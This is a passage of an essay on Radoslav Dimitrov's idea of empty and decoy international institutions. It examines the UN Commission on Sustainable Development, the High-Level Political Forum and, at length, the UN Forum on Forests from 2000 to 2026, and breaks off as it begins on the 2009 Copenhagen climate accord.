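# Empty and decoy international institutions, and whether AI summits, codes and institute networks are among them

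## What an empty institution is, and why governments would create one

An empty institution is a lasting international arrangement whose rules leave it unable to make or carry out policy. It may have a secretariat and annual sessions where ministers speak, but it cannot set rules or run or fund programmes. The term comes from Radoslav Dimitrov, a political scientist at Western University in Canada. Most of the evidence comes from environmental diplomacy, which Dimitrov has followed from inside the United Nations talks since 1999. International arrangements on artificial intelligence raise similar doubts. Since 2023 governments have held a series of AI summits, endorsed codes of conduct for AI companies and linked their national AI institutes in a network, but none of these arrangements can oblige a state to do anything.

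Governments have more than once followed failed treaty talks by creating an institution without powers. In the case of the UN Forum on Forests, they haggled over the founding text word by word to make sure that the new body could do nothing. This is puzzling because the delegations could have just gone home. The states that opposed the treaty had already won, and the states that wanted it gained nothing obvious from a powerless body.

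A treaty is an agreement that states accept as law, usually by ratifying it at home. A declaration, a code of conduct or a pledge is nonbinding, so a government that ignores one may face embarrassment but breaks no legal duty. The difference has little to do with punishment, because very few treaties in any field carry strong sanctions, as Dimitrov explained in an interview for The Ecopolitics Podcast's *Multilateral Agreements and Institutions in Global Ecopolitics* (2021). A country that violated the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, faced nothing worse than extra obligations in the next period. States still comply with most of the environmental treaties they make. That would explain why treaty supporters want a binding text and opponents resist one, since both expect it to change behaviour.

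Under a consensus rule, any one participating state can block a decision. Dimitrov told The Ecopolitics Podcast that Saudi Arabia objected to a world map of future water supply at a 2007 meeting in Valencia, where governments were approving a report by the UN's climate science panel. The other delegations opened a separate negotiation about the map, argued for a day and a half, and dropped the map. A veto can fail, as it did in 2010 when Bolivia tried to block a set of climate agreements in Cancún and the other states went ahead anyway. But a determined opponent can usually also limit an international body through its mandate, the text that lays down what the body may and may not do. It can bargain the mandate down when governments write it, and later veto any attempt to widen it.

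### Dimitrov's three hypotheses

Dimitrov defines an empty institution as something that looks like a policy agreement but that states have deliberately designed to deliver no policy. Dimitrov also calls these "hollow agreements", so an empty institution can be a document, such as the Copenhagen climate accord of 2009, as well as an organisation with a staff. The test is whether the rules would let the body formulate, carry out or fund policy if its members wanted it to. Poor results alone don't make an institution empty, because many bodies with real powers achieve little.

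Because that definition includes the word "deliberately", nobody could call an institution empty without first proving what its founders intended. It is clearer to use "empty" to describe only an institution's rules. A decoy institution is then an empty one that at least some of its founders wanted as a way to deflect demands for binding rules. The word "decoy" is also Dimitrov's, used in *Hostage to Norms* (2005) for institutions "whose function is to preempt governance".

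Dimitrov developed the argument in a 2020 article, *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics*, around three hypotheses. One is that governments create a powerless body to pre-empt a powerful one. Another is that they do it to hide a failed negotiation. Ministers who have promised a result need something to announce, and an institution accepted mainly for that purpose is a face-saving institution. This motive can influence treaty supporters as well as opponents, since both have voters at home. The third is that governments share a norm of environmental multilateralism, an expectation that states should tackle environmental problems together. Under that norm, a government looks irresponsible if it walks away from failed talks, but can look like a good citizen by joining a body that does nothing. Dimitrov used the norm to explain both why governments set up the forest forum and why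 every state takes part in it.

The hypotheses are compatible, and different states in a single negotiation may act on different ones. If governments create a body only to save face, the treaty had already failed, and the body did little harm beyond some loss of candour. But if they create it to pre-empt a treaty, it may have prevented one that supporters could have won later.

In Dimitrov's account, pre-emption begins when negotiations fail but the public still wants action. If the delegates went home with nothing, campaigners would know it and keep pushing. Instead, governments announce a new body or accord in place of a treaty, and the public takes the announcement for progress. Few people read mandates, and Dimitrov describes journalists who come for a couple of days with a superficial grasp of the issues, and civil-society observers whose badges do not admit them to many of the working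 sessions. Demand for action eases, and treaty opponents can use the new body to justify further inaction. When someone proposes binding rules again, they point to it and reply, in Dimitrov's paraphrase, "We don't need anything else."

The evidence for these steps comes from different sources. The founding text shows whether a body has any powers, and people in the room can hear a delegate cite the body as a reason to do no more. But observers of negotiations learn only second-hand whether the public is satisfied and whether that takes pressure off governments, because these are matters of domestic opinion and politics.

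Dimitrov attended 21 rounds of negotiation over ten years and draws on interviews with 44 people from 24 countries. The study covers three cases: the forest forum, the Copenhagen accord and the UN Commission on Sustainable Development. Because so much of the bargaining happens behind closed doors, this is about as good as evidence gets of what diplomats thought they were doing. The choice of cases is weaker, because Dimitrov classes all three as empty. The study can therefore show how such bodies come about, but not how often a weak body turns out to be a decoy, and it has no comparison with weak bodies that later grew stronger. Dimitrov also had a formal role from 2009 on the European Union's climate delegation, which wanted a strong treaty, and a negotiator on the losing side has reasons to see a weak outcome as deliberate where others would see deadlock.

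### The Commission on Sustainable Development, 1992 to 2013

The commission is the least dramatic of the three cases, and it shows well how an empty institution operates from day to day. It grew out of the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, where governments adopted Agenda 21, a long nonbinding plan for reconciling economic development with environmental protection. The commission's job was to follow up on what governments had agreed there. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Institutional arrangements to follow up the United Nations Conference* (1992), opens by welcoming Agenda 21 and its chapter on international institutions.

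It had few means of doing the job. The rules invited governments to report on their progress but did not require them to. Many did, and IISD, a Canadian institute that covers UN environmental meetings, cites a UN count of 405 national reports on particular themes between 2004 and 2011. But the reports differed so much in approach and method that nobody could use them to compare countries, which is the main reason to collect them.

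To illustrate what the commission produced, Dimitrov cites a draft decision from its 2008 session that asked its parent body, the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), to take note of the session. On 23 July 2008 the Council took note of the commission's report and approved the list of topics for the following year, in a decision that consists of one sentence and an agenda (ECOSOC, 2008). The session had involved two weeks of meetings in New York, and nearly 60 ministers attended its closing segment, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–16 May 2008* (2008).

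This example is a little unfair, because the commission worked in two-year cycles, with a year of review followed by a year for policy. The United Nations (2008) had scheduled the 2008 meeting as "the review session", and ECOSOC labelled the next one a "policy session", so the lack of decisions in 2008 was partly a result of the timetable. "Took note" is also a stock phrase, which the Council had used for the commission's report the year before. The commission could adopt decisions, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin records that delegates in 2008 spent part of their time on how governments had carried out earlier ones on water and sanitation. But it could not bind anyone to its decisions, and the case for calling it empty should rest on that and on the voluntary reporting, with less weight on one thin document.

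People who worked with the commission valued it for other things. IISD reports that participants at its last session, in 2013, agreed unanimously that one of its main merits was bringing in groups from outside government. They also credited it with setting the agenda on sustainable development, but complained that it was rigid and failed to join up environmental, social and economic policy.

The commission fits the description of an empty institution fairly well, but it is poor evidence that such institutions block binding rules. In 1992 there was no treaty on sustainable development as a whole under negotiation for it to pre-empt, and Agenda 21 was a plan of action from the start.

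### Can a body without powers still steer others?

The best argument against reading weak mandates as bad faith has been made about the commission's successor. Governments had lost patience with the commission by the time of the Rio+20 conference in 2012. In *The High-Level Political Forum on Sustainable Development*, Abbott and Bernstein (2015) describe how governments replaced it. Switzerland proposed an autonomous Sustainable Development Council, but the United States, Japan, Russia, China and Canada dampened enthusiasm for the proposal. Mexico and other developing countries accepted the need for reform but wanted no body outside the authority of the Economic and Social Council. Late in the talks, the developing countries' bloc suggested a "forum". The idea appealed to governments that did not want to create an autonomous institution, authorise central implementation or pay for anything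 new.

The resulting High-Level Political Forum first met in September 2013. It gathers ministers every year and heads of government every four years. Its tasks include leading on sustainable development across the whole UN system and following up on every commitment governments have made on the subject. Its members gave it no authority to adopt conventions or even formal recommendations, no substantial new money and no secretariat of its own. They also made its reviews of national progress voluntary. On paper, it looks like a decoy because it has a vast remit and no means of fulfilling it.

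Abbott and Bernstein read the same facts differently, in an earlier article that Dimitrov's answers. They argue that a body that cannot command can still orchestrate. It finds other organisations that share its goals, supports them with information, endorsement or a place to meet, and through them influences governments and companies that it could not reach directly. The secretariat of the treaty on trade in endangered species does this when it relies on TRAFFIC, a network of conservation groups, to monitor whether states comply. The G20, a club of large economies with hardly any staff, did it after the financial crash of 2008, when it gave tasks to the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank and told them to report back. The forum could do the same with UN agencies, regional commissions and development banks. On this reading, governments gave it just enough authority for that, and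 withheld more because they wanted some progress while giving up only a little sovereignty. Abbott and Bernstein write that it "seems unlikely" that governments cynically built the forum to fail, given its political profile and its likely part in pursuing the Sustainable Development Goals, which the UN was then drafting.

The prediction has held up fairly well in form and less well in substance. Beisheim and Fritzsche (2022), in *The UN High-Level Political Forum on Sustainable Development*, studied the forum's first full cycle, from 2016 to 2019, and looked closely at its review of the contested goal on peace, justice and strong institutions. They found real orchestration, mostly by the UN department that serves as the forum's secretariat, which brought outside organisations together and shaped what they did. Political conflict and scarce resources limited this orchestration, and a renegotiation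 of the forum's format in 2020 and 2021 changed nothing. Governments tried again in 2024 but "only agreed the bare minimum", according to Beisheim and Fritzsche, who judge that the forum's impact still falls short of expectations.

Orchestration is inherently limited because, as Abbott and Bernstein acknowledge, an orchestrator can enlist only those who already want roughly what it wants. That may be enough when the problem is fragmentation, with dozens of agencies working at cross purposes. It helps much less when a handful of powerful states refuse a rule, which is when people suspect a decoy.

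### Emptiness, intention and effect

Much of the argument about weak institutions goes wrong because people confuse three questions: whether the body is empty, whether anyone meant it to be, and whether it forestalled (prevented or delayed) a treaty that otherwise had a real chance. Answering yes to one doesn't answer the others. A body may be empty because exhausted negotiators could agree on nothing more. Some governments may intend a decoy that fools nobody, and an agreement with real content can still serve as an excuse. Dimitrov told The Ecopolitics Podcast that the Paris Agreement of 2015 is "not clearly" an empty institution, because it obliges governments to write climate plans and strengthen them every five years, and because many of its makers seriously wanted strong policy. But he added that states such as Saudi Arabia or Russia could use it to justify weak policies at home.

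Emptiness is the easiest to establish, because the evidence is a text anyone can read. Effect is harder, because it requires estimating what would probably have happened if governments had never created the body. If a blocking coalition would have held firm for another twenty years anyway, the empty institution prevented nothing, however cynical its founders were.

Intention is hard to prove for a different reason. A decoy works only if people believe it is real, so those who want one have every incentive to describe it as a serious first step. A lack of documents admitting the intention therefore does little to support or refute the hypothesis. States also have different intentions. Dozens of delegations sign the same text, some to avoid a treaty, some to rescue what they can, and many because everyone else is signing.

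We can't tell from a body's founding text what governments intended, either. Dimitrov looks at bodies with ambitious titles and no powers and infers that governments wanted nothing to happen. Abbott and Bernstein look at a similar body and infer that governments wanted it to work through others, though they admit that they have no evidence of any negotiator using the word "orchestration" at the time. Both arguments infer a purpose from the gap between the body's task and its tools, but that gap is equally consistent with either purpose. Telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the text, such as who proposed the body, what those states had recently opposed, which powers they struck from the drafts, and what their delegates said in private. If a government cites the body as an excuse ten years later, that is also weak evidence of what the founders intended, because governments use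 whatever excuses are available.

Some scholars doubt that states build institutions to fail. Julia Gray, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, considers the idea in *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) and mostly rejects it. She starts from an older argument about American government agencies, in which rival factions each fight for their own interests over an agency's design and the compromise produces an agency that cannot function. Gray thinks this argument applies poorly to international organisations because no state has to create one, and she questions why governments would repeatedly rent buildings and hire staff for organisations they expected to achieve nothing.

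Dimitrov's norm is one answer to this question. If governments feel they cannot be seen to abandon a problem, they have a kind of obligation, and a powerless body is the cheapest way to meet it. Gray's point is also weaker for bodies with lower running costs. The organisations in Gray's study have headquarters and permanent employees, whereas the High-Level Political Forum borrows its staff from an existing UN department, and an accord or a series of meetings can cost even less. The argument about factions remains a third possible explanation, alongside bad faith and orchestration, because it shows how a body can end up useless without anyone having wanted that.

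### Dormant organisations, and problems with no institution

Gray mainly studies organisations that stop working after they are founded. Gray examined 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013, all of which aimed for at least free trade among their members. To judge whether each was working, Gray used a standard economic model that predicts how much two countries would trade based on the size of their economies, the distance between them, and whether they share a border, a language or a colonial past. An organisation counted as alive in a given year if it met and its members traded at least as much as the model predicted. It was a "zombie" if it kept operating but its members traded less than predicted, and dead if it had ceased to function. About 52 per cent were classed as alive, nearly 38 per cent as zombies and about 10 per cent as dead.

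Gray attributes the differences to the quality and autonomy of staff. Organisations were more likely to be alive if their officials had real autonomy, and also if they were based in cities where capable people wanted to live. Gray measured a city's appeal by the hardship bonus that the US State Department pays its employees there. The Caribbean Community put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, in the 1970s, when the country was doing reasonably well. By 2007 the bonus for Georgetown was 25 per cent and the secretariat struggled to fill its senior posts, which nobody had planned. The trade measure is crude because it misses organisations that found a new purpose. The Economic Community of West African States, for example, did little for trade but became an effective peacekeeper.

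A zombie and an empty institution can look alike from outside, since both meet regularly without producing results. But a zombie falls short of goals that its members gave it some means to pursue, and better staff or a better location might revive it. An empty institution may do everything its mandate allows. The Commission on Sustainable Development, for example, looked healthy if judged by its full calendar and hundreds of reports. *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026) distinguishes organisations that lack the capacity to act from those whose members will not authorise them to act. Extra money can help with a lack of capacity, but it does not resolve a disagreement among the members. An empty institution is the extreme case of such a disagreement, because its rules contain it from the start.

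Dormancy can even be useful, because a quiet organisation keeps its legal standing, contacts and institutional memory, and governments can revive it when politics change. Gray's example is the body that the United States set up in 1948 to coordinate Marshall Plan aid in Europe. It lost its purpose when the aid wound down in the 1950s, but its members kept meeting, and in 1961 they turned it into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which still publishes economic data and reviews its members' policies. Governments also close organisations more readily than their reputation suggests. More than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 have died, according to *Death of international organizations*. So when an empty one survives, governments have in a sense chosen to keep it, even if only to avoid an argument about closing it.

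Some problems have no international institution, a situation political scientists call a nonregime. These problems are the natural comparison for the pre-emption hypothesis. If empty institutions reduce demand for binding rules, campaigners should stay angry for longer about a problem with no institution, and governments should return to it sooner. But a fair comparison is hard because the two groups of problems differed before any institution was created. Governments set up empty institutions where public demand is strong and agreement is out of reach, and create none where few people are asking for one.

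## The UN Forum on Forests

By 1990 many voters in rich countries wanted their governments to do something about tropical deforestation. At their Houston summit that July, the leaders of the G7 industrial democracies said they were ready to negotiate a global forest convention and wanted it finished by 1992, the year of the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Many tropical countries objected, Malaysia and India most loudly. They regarded forests as a national resource and did not see why countries that had long ago cleared much of their own forest should have a say over theirs.

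The talks before Rio produced no convention on forests, although the summit settled the terms of three other conventions, including the one on biological diversity. Countries were "much divided" on forests, according to *International Dialogue*, a review by FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency. On forests, delegates agreed only on a chapter of Agenda 21 and a text known as the Forest Principles. The text's full title begins "Non-legally Binding Authoritative Statement of Principles", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 12–16 February 2001* (2001).

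The Commission on Sustainable Development then handed the subject to a temporary body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Forests, which met four times between 1995 and 1997. The panel drew up about 140 proposals for action, but its members could not agree on money, trade or whether to start treaty talks. In 1997 the General Assembly replaced it with another temporary body, the Intergovernmental Forum on Forests, and told it to "work towards consensus" on international arrangements, such as a binding instrument. Together the two bodies produced more than 270 proposals. By 2004 most countries had not decided whether to carry them out, according to *United Nations Forum on Forests fails to propose reforms*, a report in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth.

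Governments failed to agree on a forest treaty in 1992 and again in 1997, before anyone had created a permanent forest body.

### Who wanted a treaty in 2000

The Intergovernmental Forum began its last session in New York on 31 January 2000, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 31 January* (2000) records what each delegation wanted. Canada asked for a committee to negotiate a convention. Switzerland and Poland suggested a framework convention with regional protocols, and Russia, Turkey, Malaysia and Benin were among the others that supported a treaty. The European Union also preferred a treaty, but it announced on the opening day that it was open to other proposals, which probably weakened its bargaining position.

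The United States and Australia each proposed a nonbinding arrangement. New Zealand argued that treaty talks would delay practical work, India opposed a treaty outright, and Brazil argued that governments lacked the consensus and knowledge to start negotiating one. Zambia, speaking for Africa's environment ministers, said African countries would not support a treaty without a credible way to pay for it.

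The dispute cut across the divide between rich and poor countries, and two important states had switched sides since the run-up to Rio. The United States had joined the G7 call for a convention but now opposed one, while Malaysia had led the resistance but now supported one. Their interests had more to do with trade and money than with how much forest they wanted to save. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, some treaty supporters hoped for new finance and others for a regime that would protect their trade. An agreed international standard could help a timber exporter defend itself against boycotts and import bans.

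### The last night of talks

In Dimitrov's account, the United States proposed a forum as the alternative to a treaty, then refused wording that would have led to treaty negotiations. The public record supports part of this. On the second day, the United States called for a nonbinding arrangement under the Commission on Sustainable Development. But the Forum's design developed from a text that the two co-chairs, from Iran and Finland, circulated on 4 February. They proposed a "UN Forest Council" with a small secretariat. Some countries disliked the word "Council", and the G-77/China, the bloc of developing countries, asked for a "forum" that would develop policy and coordinate its implementation. Three days later, the draft contained both a UN Forum on Forests and a committee to negotiate a treaty.

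Opponents of a treaty wanted a forum but no treaty. Some treaty supporters then refused to accept any mention of a forum unless the text also mentioned a treaty. When opponents put the treaty in square brackets, which the UN uses to mark disputed wording, one developed country asked for brackets around the forum as well.

The final plenary opened at midnight on Friday 11 February. Delegates adopted the rest of the report but could not settle the text on the new forest body. At two in the morning the G-77/China reported that it could not agree on wording. Bagher Asadi, the Iranian co-chair, told delegates that progress depended on a single paragraph, about starting a process to consider preparing a legal framework. Canada wanted the text to refer to developing a legal framework, but the G-77/China opposed the word "develop". At 2:15 Asadi sent the "key delegates" away to talk in private, and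 he returned with an agreed text at 5:55.

Under that text, governments would, within five years, "consider with a view to recommending the parameters of a mandate", and that mandate would be for developing a legal framework to cover every kind of forest. Campaigners nicknamed it the "Monty Python paragraph", after the British comedy group.

The joke is fair, because the clause puts several steps between governments and a treaty. They would have to consider the matter, agree to recommend something, and settle the outline of a mandate. Somebody would then have to grant the mandate before negotiators could begin. Since "with a view to" describes an aim, governments could satisfy the clause by considering the matter and recommending nothing. Canada got a form of the word "develop" into the text, but at the end of the sentence, where it committed nobody.

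Both sides claimed success. Canada's delegate was proud of achieving what the country "has wanted for so long", while the United States spoke of a new stage in international forest policy. One delegate told the Earth Negotiations Bulletin that in five years "a vast array of lawyers" would try to work out what the negotiators had meant.

It is harder to establish who insisted on which words between 2:15 and 5:55. The Bulletin doesn't name countries when it reports on private consultations, so we depend on Dimitrov, who was following the talks, for the American part in those hours. The Bulletin names the source of only one objection to a word that night, the G-77/China. Both accounts can be true, since the United States and many developing countries opposed a treaty for different reasons. Dimitrov also worked for the Bulletin at some of these forest meetings, so the two are not always independent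 sources when they agree.

### What Resolution 2000/35 allows the Forum to do

The UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) adopted a revised version of the February text as Resolution 2000/35, without a vote, on 18 October 2000, according to its *Report on the 4th session of the Intergovernmental Forum on Forests* (2000). The revision slightly weakened the treaty supporters' position further. Under the February text, the Council and the General Assembly would consider the question of a legal framework. The resolution gave that job to the new Forum, which could only make a recommendation to the Council, and through the Council to the Assembly.

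Dimitrov describes the result as a hollow body "deliberately deprived of decision-making powers", and says its whole mandate is in subparagraph 4(f). Under that subparagraph, the Forum is asked to look for ways to strengthen "synergies and coordination", including by making its session reports available to other UN bodies. If that were its whole mandate, the Forum would do little more than circulate reports.

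The resolution, most of which FAO (2001) reproduced for its own members, is broader than that. Its second paragraph lists six functions, under which the Forum is to promote the proposals for action, provide a place for "continued policy development", monitor progress through reports from governments, and "catalyse, mobilize and generate financial resources", among other things. The Forum's members have voting rights, so the founding text does not give each of them a veto. The Forum can recommend setting up temporary expert groups, and the resolution requires a review of the whole arrangement after five years, including the Forum's place in the UN system.

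Dimitrov's reading does have some basis in the drafting. The resolution assigns those six functions to the "international arrangement on forests", which includes a partnership of existing agencies as well as the Forum, and its fourth paragraph describes how the Forum itself should work. But the Forum is the only part of the arrangement where governments meet to make decisions, so it's artificial to say the functions aren't the Forum's.

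The Forum's lack of means matters more. The resolution calls for raising money but creates no forest fund, only a trust fund that donors may pay into to help the Forum and its secretariat get started. It also calls for monitoring but does not require governments to report. A vote in the Forum could produce a recommendation to the Economic and Social Council but could not bind any state. The Forum can therefore formulate voluntary policy, which makes it slightly less empty than Dimitrov suggests, but it cannot fund that policy or require anyone to follow it.

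Readers at the time could easily miss all this. India Environment Portal's *United Nations* (2000), a short news item from that November, reported that the new forum "will develop a legal framework for managing all types of forests". The writer mistook a promise to consider the outline of a mandate for a promise of law. This mistake would have to be common for an empty institution to relieve pressure on governments, but one news item is not evidence of what the public in general believed.

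### Why treaty supporters and campaigners weakened it too

Supporters of a forest treaty, like its opponents, had their own reasons to keep the Forum weak. If the Forum worked well, opponents could say that a treaty was unnecessary. If it remained obviously inadequate and came up for review in five years, supporters could still argue for a treaty. Canada's plan in 2000 combined a transitional phase for carrying out the existing proposals with a committee that would draft a convention.

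The clearest evidence for this comes from the 2005 review. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–27 May 2005* (2005), the EU and Switzerland objected to strengthening the Forum's secretariat and enhancing its mandate. The EU also first asked to delete text that would have set up a voluntary code on forests, while asking the General Assembly to open treaty negotiations. It argued for a detailed code once a treaty looked out of reach. A government would behave this way if it thought voluntary arrangements might get in the way of a treaty, although European delegates may simply have thought the Forum was a poor investment.

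The delegations split differently over money. Developing countries, including treaty opponents such as India, wanted a global forest fund. The rich countries refused, whether or not they wanted a treaty. In 2000 they insisted that the report record a lack of consensus on a fund, and in 2005 the United States, the EU and Switzerland all opposed one. Treaty opponents kept the Forum from making binding rules, and the donors' refusal left it without money to spend. A government that wanted the institution to do nothing would not have asked for a permanent forum and a facility to channel funds, as India did. The charge that governments deliberately built a hollow body fits the United States much better than it fits most of the developing countries that also opposed a treaty.

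Many campaign groups disliked both the treaty and the Forum. Some feared that a treaty negotiated by timber-exporting governments would make bad forestry respectable. Indigenous peoples feared that it would further restrict their rights to live from the forest. As for the Forum, the Global Forest Policy Project advised governments in 2000 against creating yet another discussion body, and Friends of the Earth International preferred making better use of existing agreements. Shortly before the Forum started work, the World Rainforest Movement wrote that the process "seemed to have moved more backwards than forward".

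The campaigners had better options elsewhere. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, indigenous groups could join a working group as participants, whereas the Forum placed them among nine "major groups" that also included business and industry. By 2005 some were threatening to walk out. The organisations that followed the forest talks most closely were not fooled by the Forum, and many had not been asking for a treaty anyway. Their response does not fit the theory of empty institutions, in which civil society is supposed to relax once governments announce a new body.

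### From the collapse of 2005 to the extension of 2015

The deadline in the five-year clause fell at the Forum's fifth session, in May 2005. The Economic and Social Council had already set up an expert group to consider the "parameters of a mandate" before the session (ECOSOC 2003), so the promised consideration did at least take place. The experts found that binding and nonbinding arrangements would need many of the same elements. A treaty would add a legal duty to report on forests and send a stronger signal that forests were a global priority.

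Nearly everyone agreed that the arrangement had to change, and even the United States complained that it had failed to put forests high on the political agenda. But the delegations disagreed about the remedy much as before. The EU, with South Korea's support, proposed text that called a treaty the best option and asked the General Assembly to set up a negotiating committee. Canada and Norway also wanted a treaty, China expressed support for one, and Argentina preferred a binding instrument. The United States asked to delete the paragraph on a treaty. Brazil, India and Nigeria were also opposed, and the G-77/China proposed to return to the matter in 2015, though some of its members disagreed.

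According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the talks then broke down over much weaker measures. A voluntary code was meant as a compromise that would let everyone set the treaty aside, but Brazil rejected even that, and the United States would accept a code only as a general statement of political commitment. The EU had arrived with numerical targets, including halving the global deforestation rate by 2015. It dropped them in the hope of getting firm commitments in return, but did not get any. Brazil eventually accepted "global goals", including one to reverse the loss of forest cover, on the understanding that nobody had to achieve them. The United States, the G-77/China and Russia wanted to delete any mention of peer review or independent evaluation of countries' performance.

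The session ended without a ministerial statement. Delegates tentatively agreed on four unquantified goals and forwarded the rest of the draft, still full of bracketed text, to the following year's meeting. Under the draft, governments could consider the option of a treaty in the 2015 review. Some delegates publicly threatened to leave the Forum, and a few hinted that they might pursue a forest agreement outside it.

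They settled for less over the next two years. The Forum finalised the four goals in February 2006 and asked for a nonbinding instrument by the following session. ECOSOC's *Outcome of the sixth session of the United Nations Forum on Forests* (2006) also reaffirmed, near the top, states' sovereign right to exploit their own resources. In April 2007 the Forum adopted the "non-legally binding instrument on all types of forests" and a programme of work that ran to 2015.

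In 2015 governments extended the arrangement to 2030 and asked for a strategic plan. They also agreed to rename the instrument the "UN Forest Instrument". Unlike the title of the 1992 Forest Principles, the new name does not indicate that the document is non-binding, so readers have to open it to find out.

### The session of May 2026

The Forum met for the 21st time in New York from 11 to 15 May 2026, with about 400 people attending. It has a plan with six global goals for 2030, and its secretariat reported that the trend for forests was in the right direction but too slow. That description was too favorable, because the same report put the net loss of forest area at 40 million hectares over ten years. Countries spent about $84 billion on sustainable forest management in 2023, while the estimated need is $300 billion a year.

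The Forum depends on reporting because it can do little else, and fewer members are reporting. The secretariat received 48 voluntary national reports in the latest cycle, four fewer than in the previous one and from less than a quarter of the members. The Forum's finances have declined more sharply. Voluntary contributions to its trust fund fell by 53 per cent in 2025, and UN-wide cuts reduced its regular budget by 15 per cent. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–15 May 2026* (2026) quotes one delegate who wondered whether relying on particular countries to pay for particular activities was "any way to run a global body".

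Another participant suggested that donors stay away because the Forum is "a talk shop". It carries out no projects, so it cannot receive money from the large environmental funds. Some governments that want to spend money on forests prefer the Tropical Forest Forever Facility, a fund launched at the 2025 climate conference in Brazil. That fund had already secured $6.7 billion in pledges. The Forum's lack of means, which governments built into it in 2000, is now also a reason not to fund it.

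The United States had preferred the Forum to a treaty, and was once an active participant and a leading donor to the trust fund. It appeared at the meeting only once during the week, to dissociate itself from the election of an Iranian vice-chair, which the Forum had agreed to two years earlier.

Members have not yet decided what should follow in 2030. Malaysia recommended an enhanced framework similar to those for biodiversity and climate, both of which rest on treaties, though the Bulletin does not record whether Malaysia was asking for binding rules. The Philippines wanted a review that looks ahead to stronger forest governance after 2030, and Brazil wanted to consider all options for supporting the arrangement. The UN Forum on Forests' *Outcome of the twenty first session of the United Nations Forum* (2026), the resolution that members adopted by consensus on the last day, does not choose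 among these proposals or mention a treaty. In it, members asked the Forum's officers to hold regular online consultations and the secretariat to propose a plan for the review. The Forum will decide on that plan at its 2028 session.

### Did the Forum forestall a treaty?

The Forum did not cause the failure to agree a forest treaty in 2000, because the deadlock began before the Forum existed. If it helped prevent a treaty later, it did so by taking pressure off treaty opponents or giving supporters a reason to wait.

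There is some evidence that opponents of a treaty used the Forum as an excuse. Dimitrov told The Ecopolitics Podcast that governments cite it to justify doing nothing more, and the public statements of 2005 are consistent with that. Nigeria opposed a treaty and called for a stronger Forum in the same speech. Brazil rejected a treaty, a code and numerical targets, and wanted the future arrangement to centre on a strengthened Forum. But Brazil had made almost the same argument in 2000, before the Forum existed, when it pointed to the Forest Principles as the most comprehensive instrument available. A state that wants to cite an existing arrangement can usually find one, so without the Forum, opponents would still have had an excuse, though a slightly worse one.

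The argument about delay is a bit stronger. The 2000 clause postponed the question for five years, the 2005 draft for another ten, and the next full review is now due in 2030. Treaty supporters largely kept to this schedule. They might have done better to leave and negotiate among themselves, as some threatened to do in 2005. Canada and Russia, which have two of the world's largest forest areas, both supported a treaty in 2000, so an agreement without Brazil and the United States would still have covered a great deal of forest.

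However, something close to that experiment has taken place. In 2011 European forest ministers, including Russia's, opened negotiations on a binding forest agreement for Europe alone. Neither Brazil nor the United States had a vote, and most of the governments negotiating had spent years asking for a global treaty. The talks ended in 2013 without an agreement, and it's hard to blame the UN Forum for that. The failure suggests that support for a treaty was weaker than the speeches in New York implied, and that a coalition of willing governments would probably have struggled in 2000 as well.

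The Forum probably did not prevent a treaty that governments could otherwise have had, but it may have helped keep the subject in a venue where nothing would come of it. The United States and some other opponents seem to have wanted a forum to avoid a treaty, which makes it a decoy for them. For many other governments, it was a way to avoid going home with nothing. At the end of the 2000 session, delegates told the Bulletin that the real challenge would be convincing their own capitals that they had made progress.

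Other explanations for the missing treaty do not involve the Forum. Deborah Davenport's *An Alternative Explanation for the Failure of the UNCED Forest Negotiations* (2005) focuses on costs and benefits in the talks before Rio. A treaty would have asked tropical countries to give up income from logging and farming, and the countries that wanted it, above all the United States, did not value it enough to compensate them or press them hard. Later events fit this explanation well. In 2000 rich countries tried to replace "new and additional" money with "innovative" funding, and in 2005 their motto was "No goals, no money". Developing countries had heard such promises before the desertification convention and did not believe them. The explanation fits Brazil less well, since in 2005 it resisted even goals that would have cost it nothing.

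David Humphreys, a British political scientist, puts more weight on economic ideology. In *Logjam* (2006), he argues that governments had come to take free trade and private investment as given and expected forest policy to adapt to them, so they kept choosing voluntary measures and partnerships with business. Some of the negotiators saw it similarly. On the last morning in 2000 the G-77/China declared that the real issue was control of the world market in forest products, and in 2026 delegates were still arguing about whether action on deforestation must be consistent with World Trade Organization rules. Trade ideology may explain why forest policy took the form it did, but it can't be the whole reason that forests have no treaty, because governments with the same economic beliefs signed binding treaties on other environmental problems in those years.

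Another view is that forest rules exist but have moved elsewhere. The Forest Stewardship Council, a private body that certifies timber from well-managed forests, started in 1993, the year after governments failed to agree on a forest convention at Rio. The EU has prohibited the sale of illegally logged timber since 2013. In 2023 it also passed a law against selling or exporting certain goods produced on recently cleared land, but it has repeatedly postponed applying that law. Climate negotiators have taken up deforestation as a source of emissions, and the biodiversity convention covers forests as habitats. These measures are patchy, and the EU's laws do not cover goods that other countries trade among themselves. But some carry penalties, which no draft forest convention was likely to include.

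If this view is right, demand for forest rules persisted after governments created the Forum, but campaigners, importing countries and donors took it to places where they could get a decision. That would also explain why so few governments were asking for a forest treaty in May 2026, even though the United States was barely present to oppose one.

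## The Copenhagen climate accord of 2009

Climate negotiators already had two treaties, whereas forest negotiators never got one. The UN climate convention of 1992 required every member to develop national climate policies and report on them. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added emissions targets, but only for developed countries and for the years 2008 to 2012. According to *A Tale of Two Architectures* (Bodansky, 2011), the countries willing to accept such targets produced about a quarter of the world's carbon dioxide. The United States never ratified Kyoto, and China and India had no targets under it.

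Governments set the Copenhagen conference of December 2009 as the deadline for deciding what should come next. Many people expected a new treaty. More than a hundred heads of state or government decided to attend, and the conference's unofficial slogan was "Seal the deal".

### The plan made in Barcelona

Delegations met in Barcelona a month before the conference. According to Dimitrov's 2020 article on empty institutions, they gave up on a treaty at that meeting and planned a "comprehensive decision" that would look like success. One European delegation argued that open failure would do more good.

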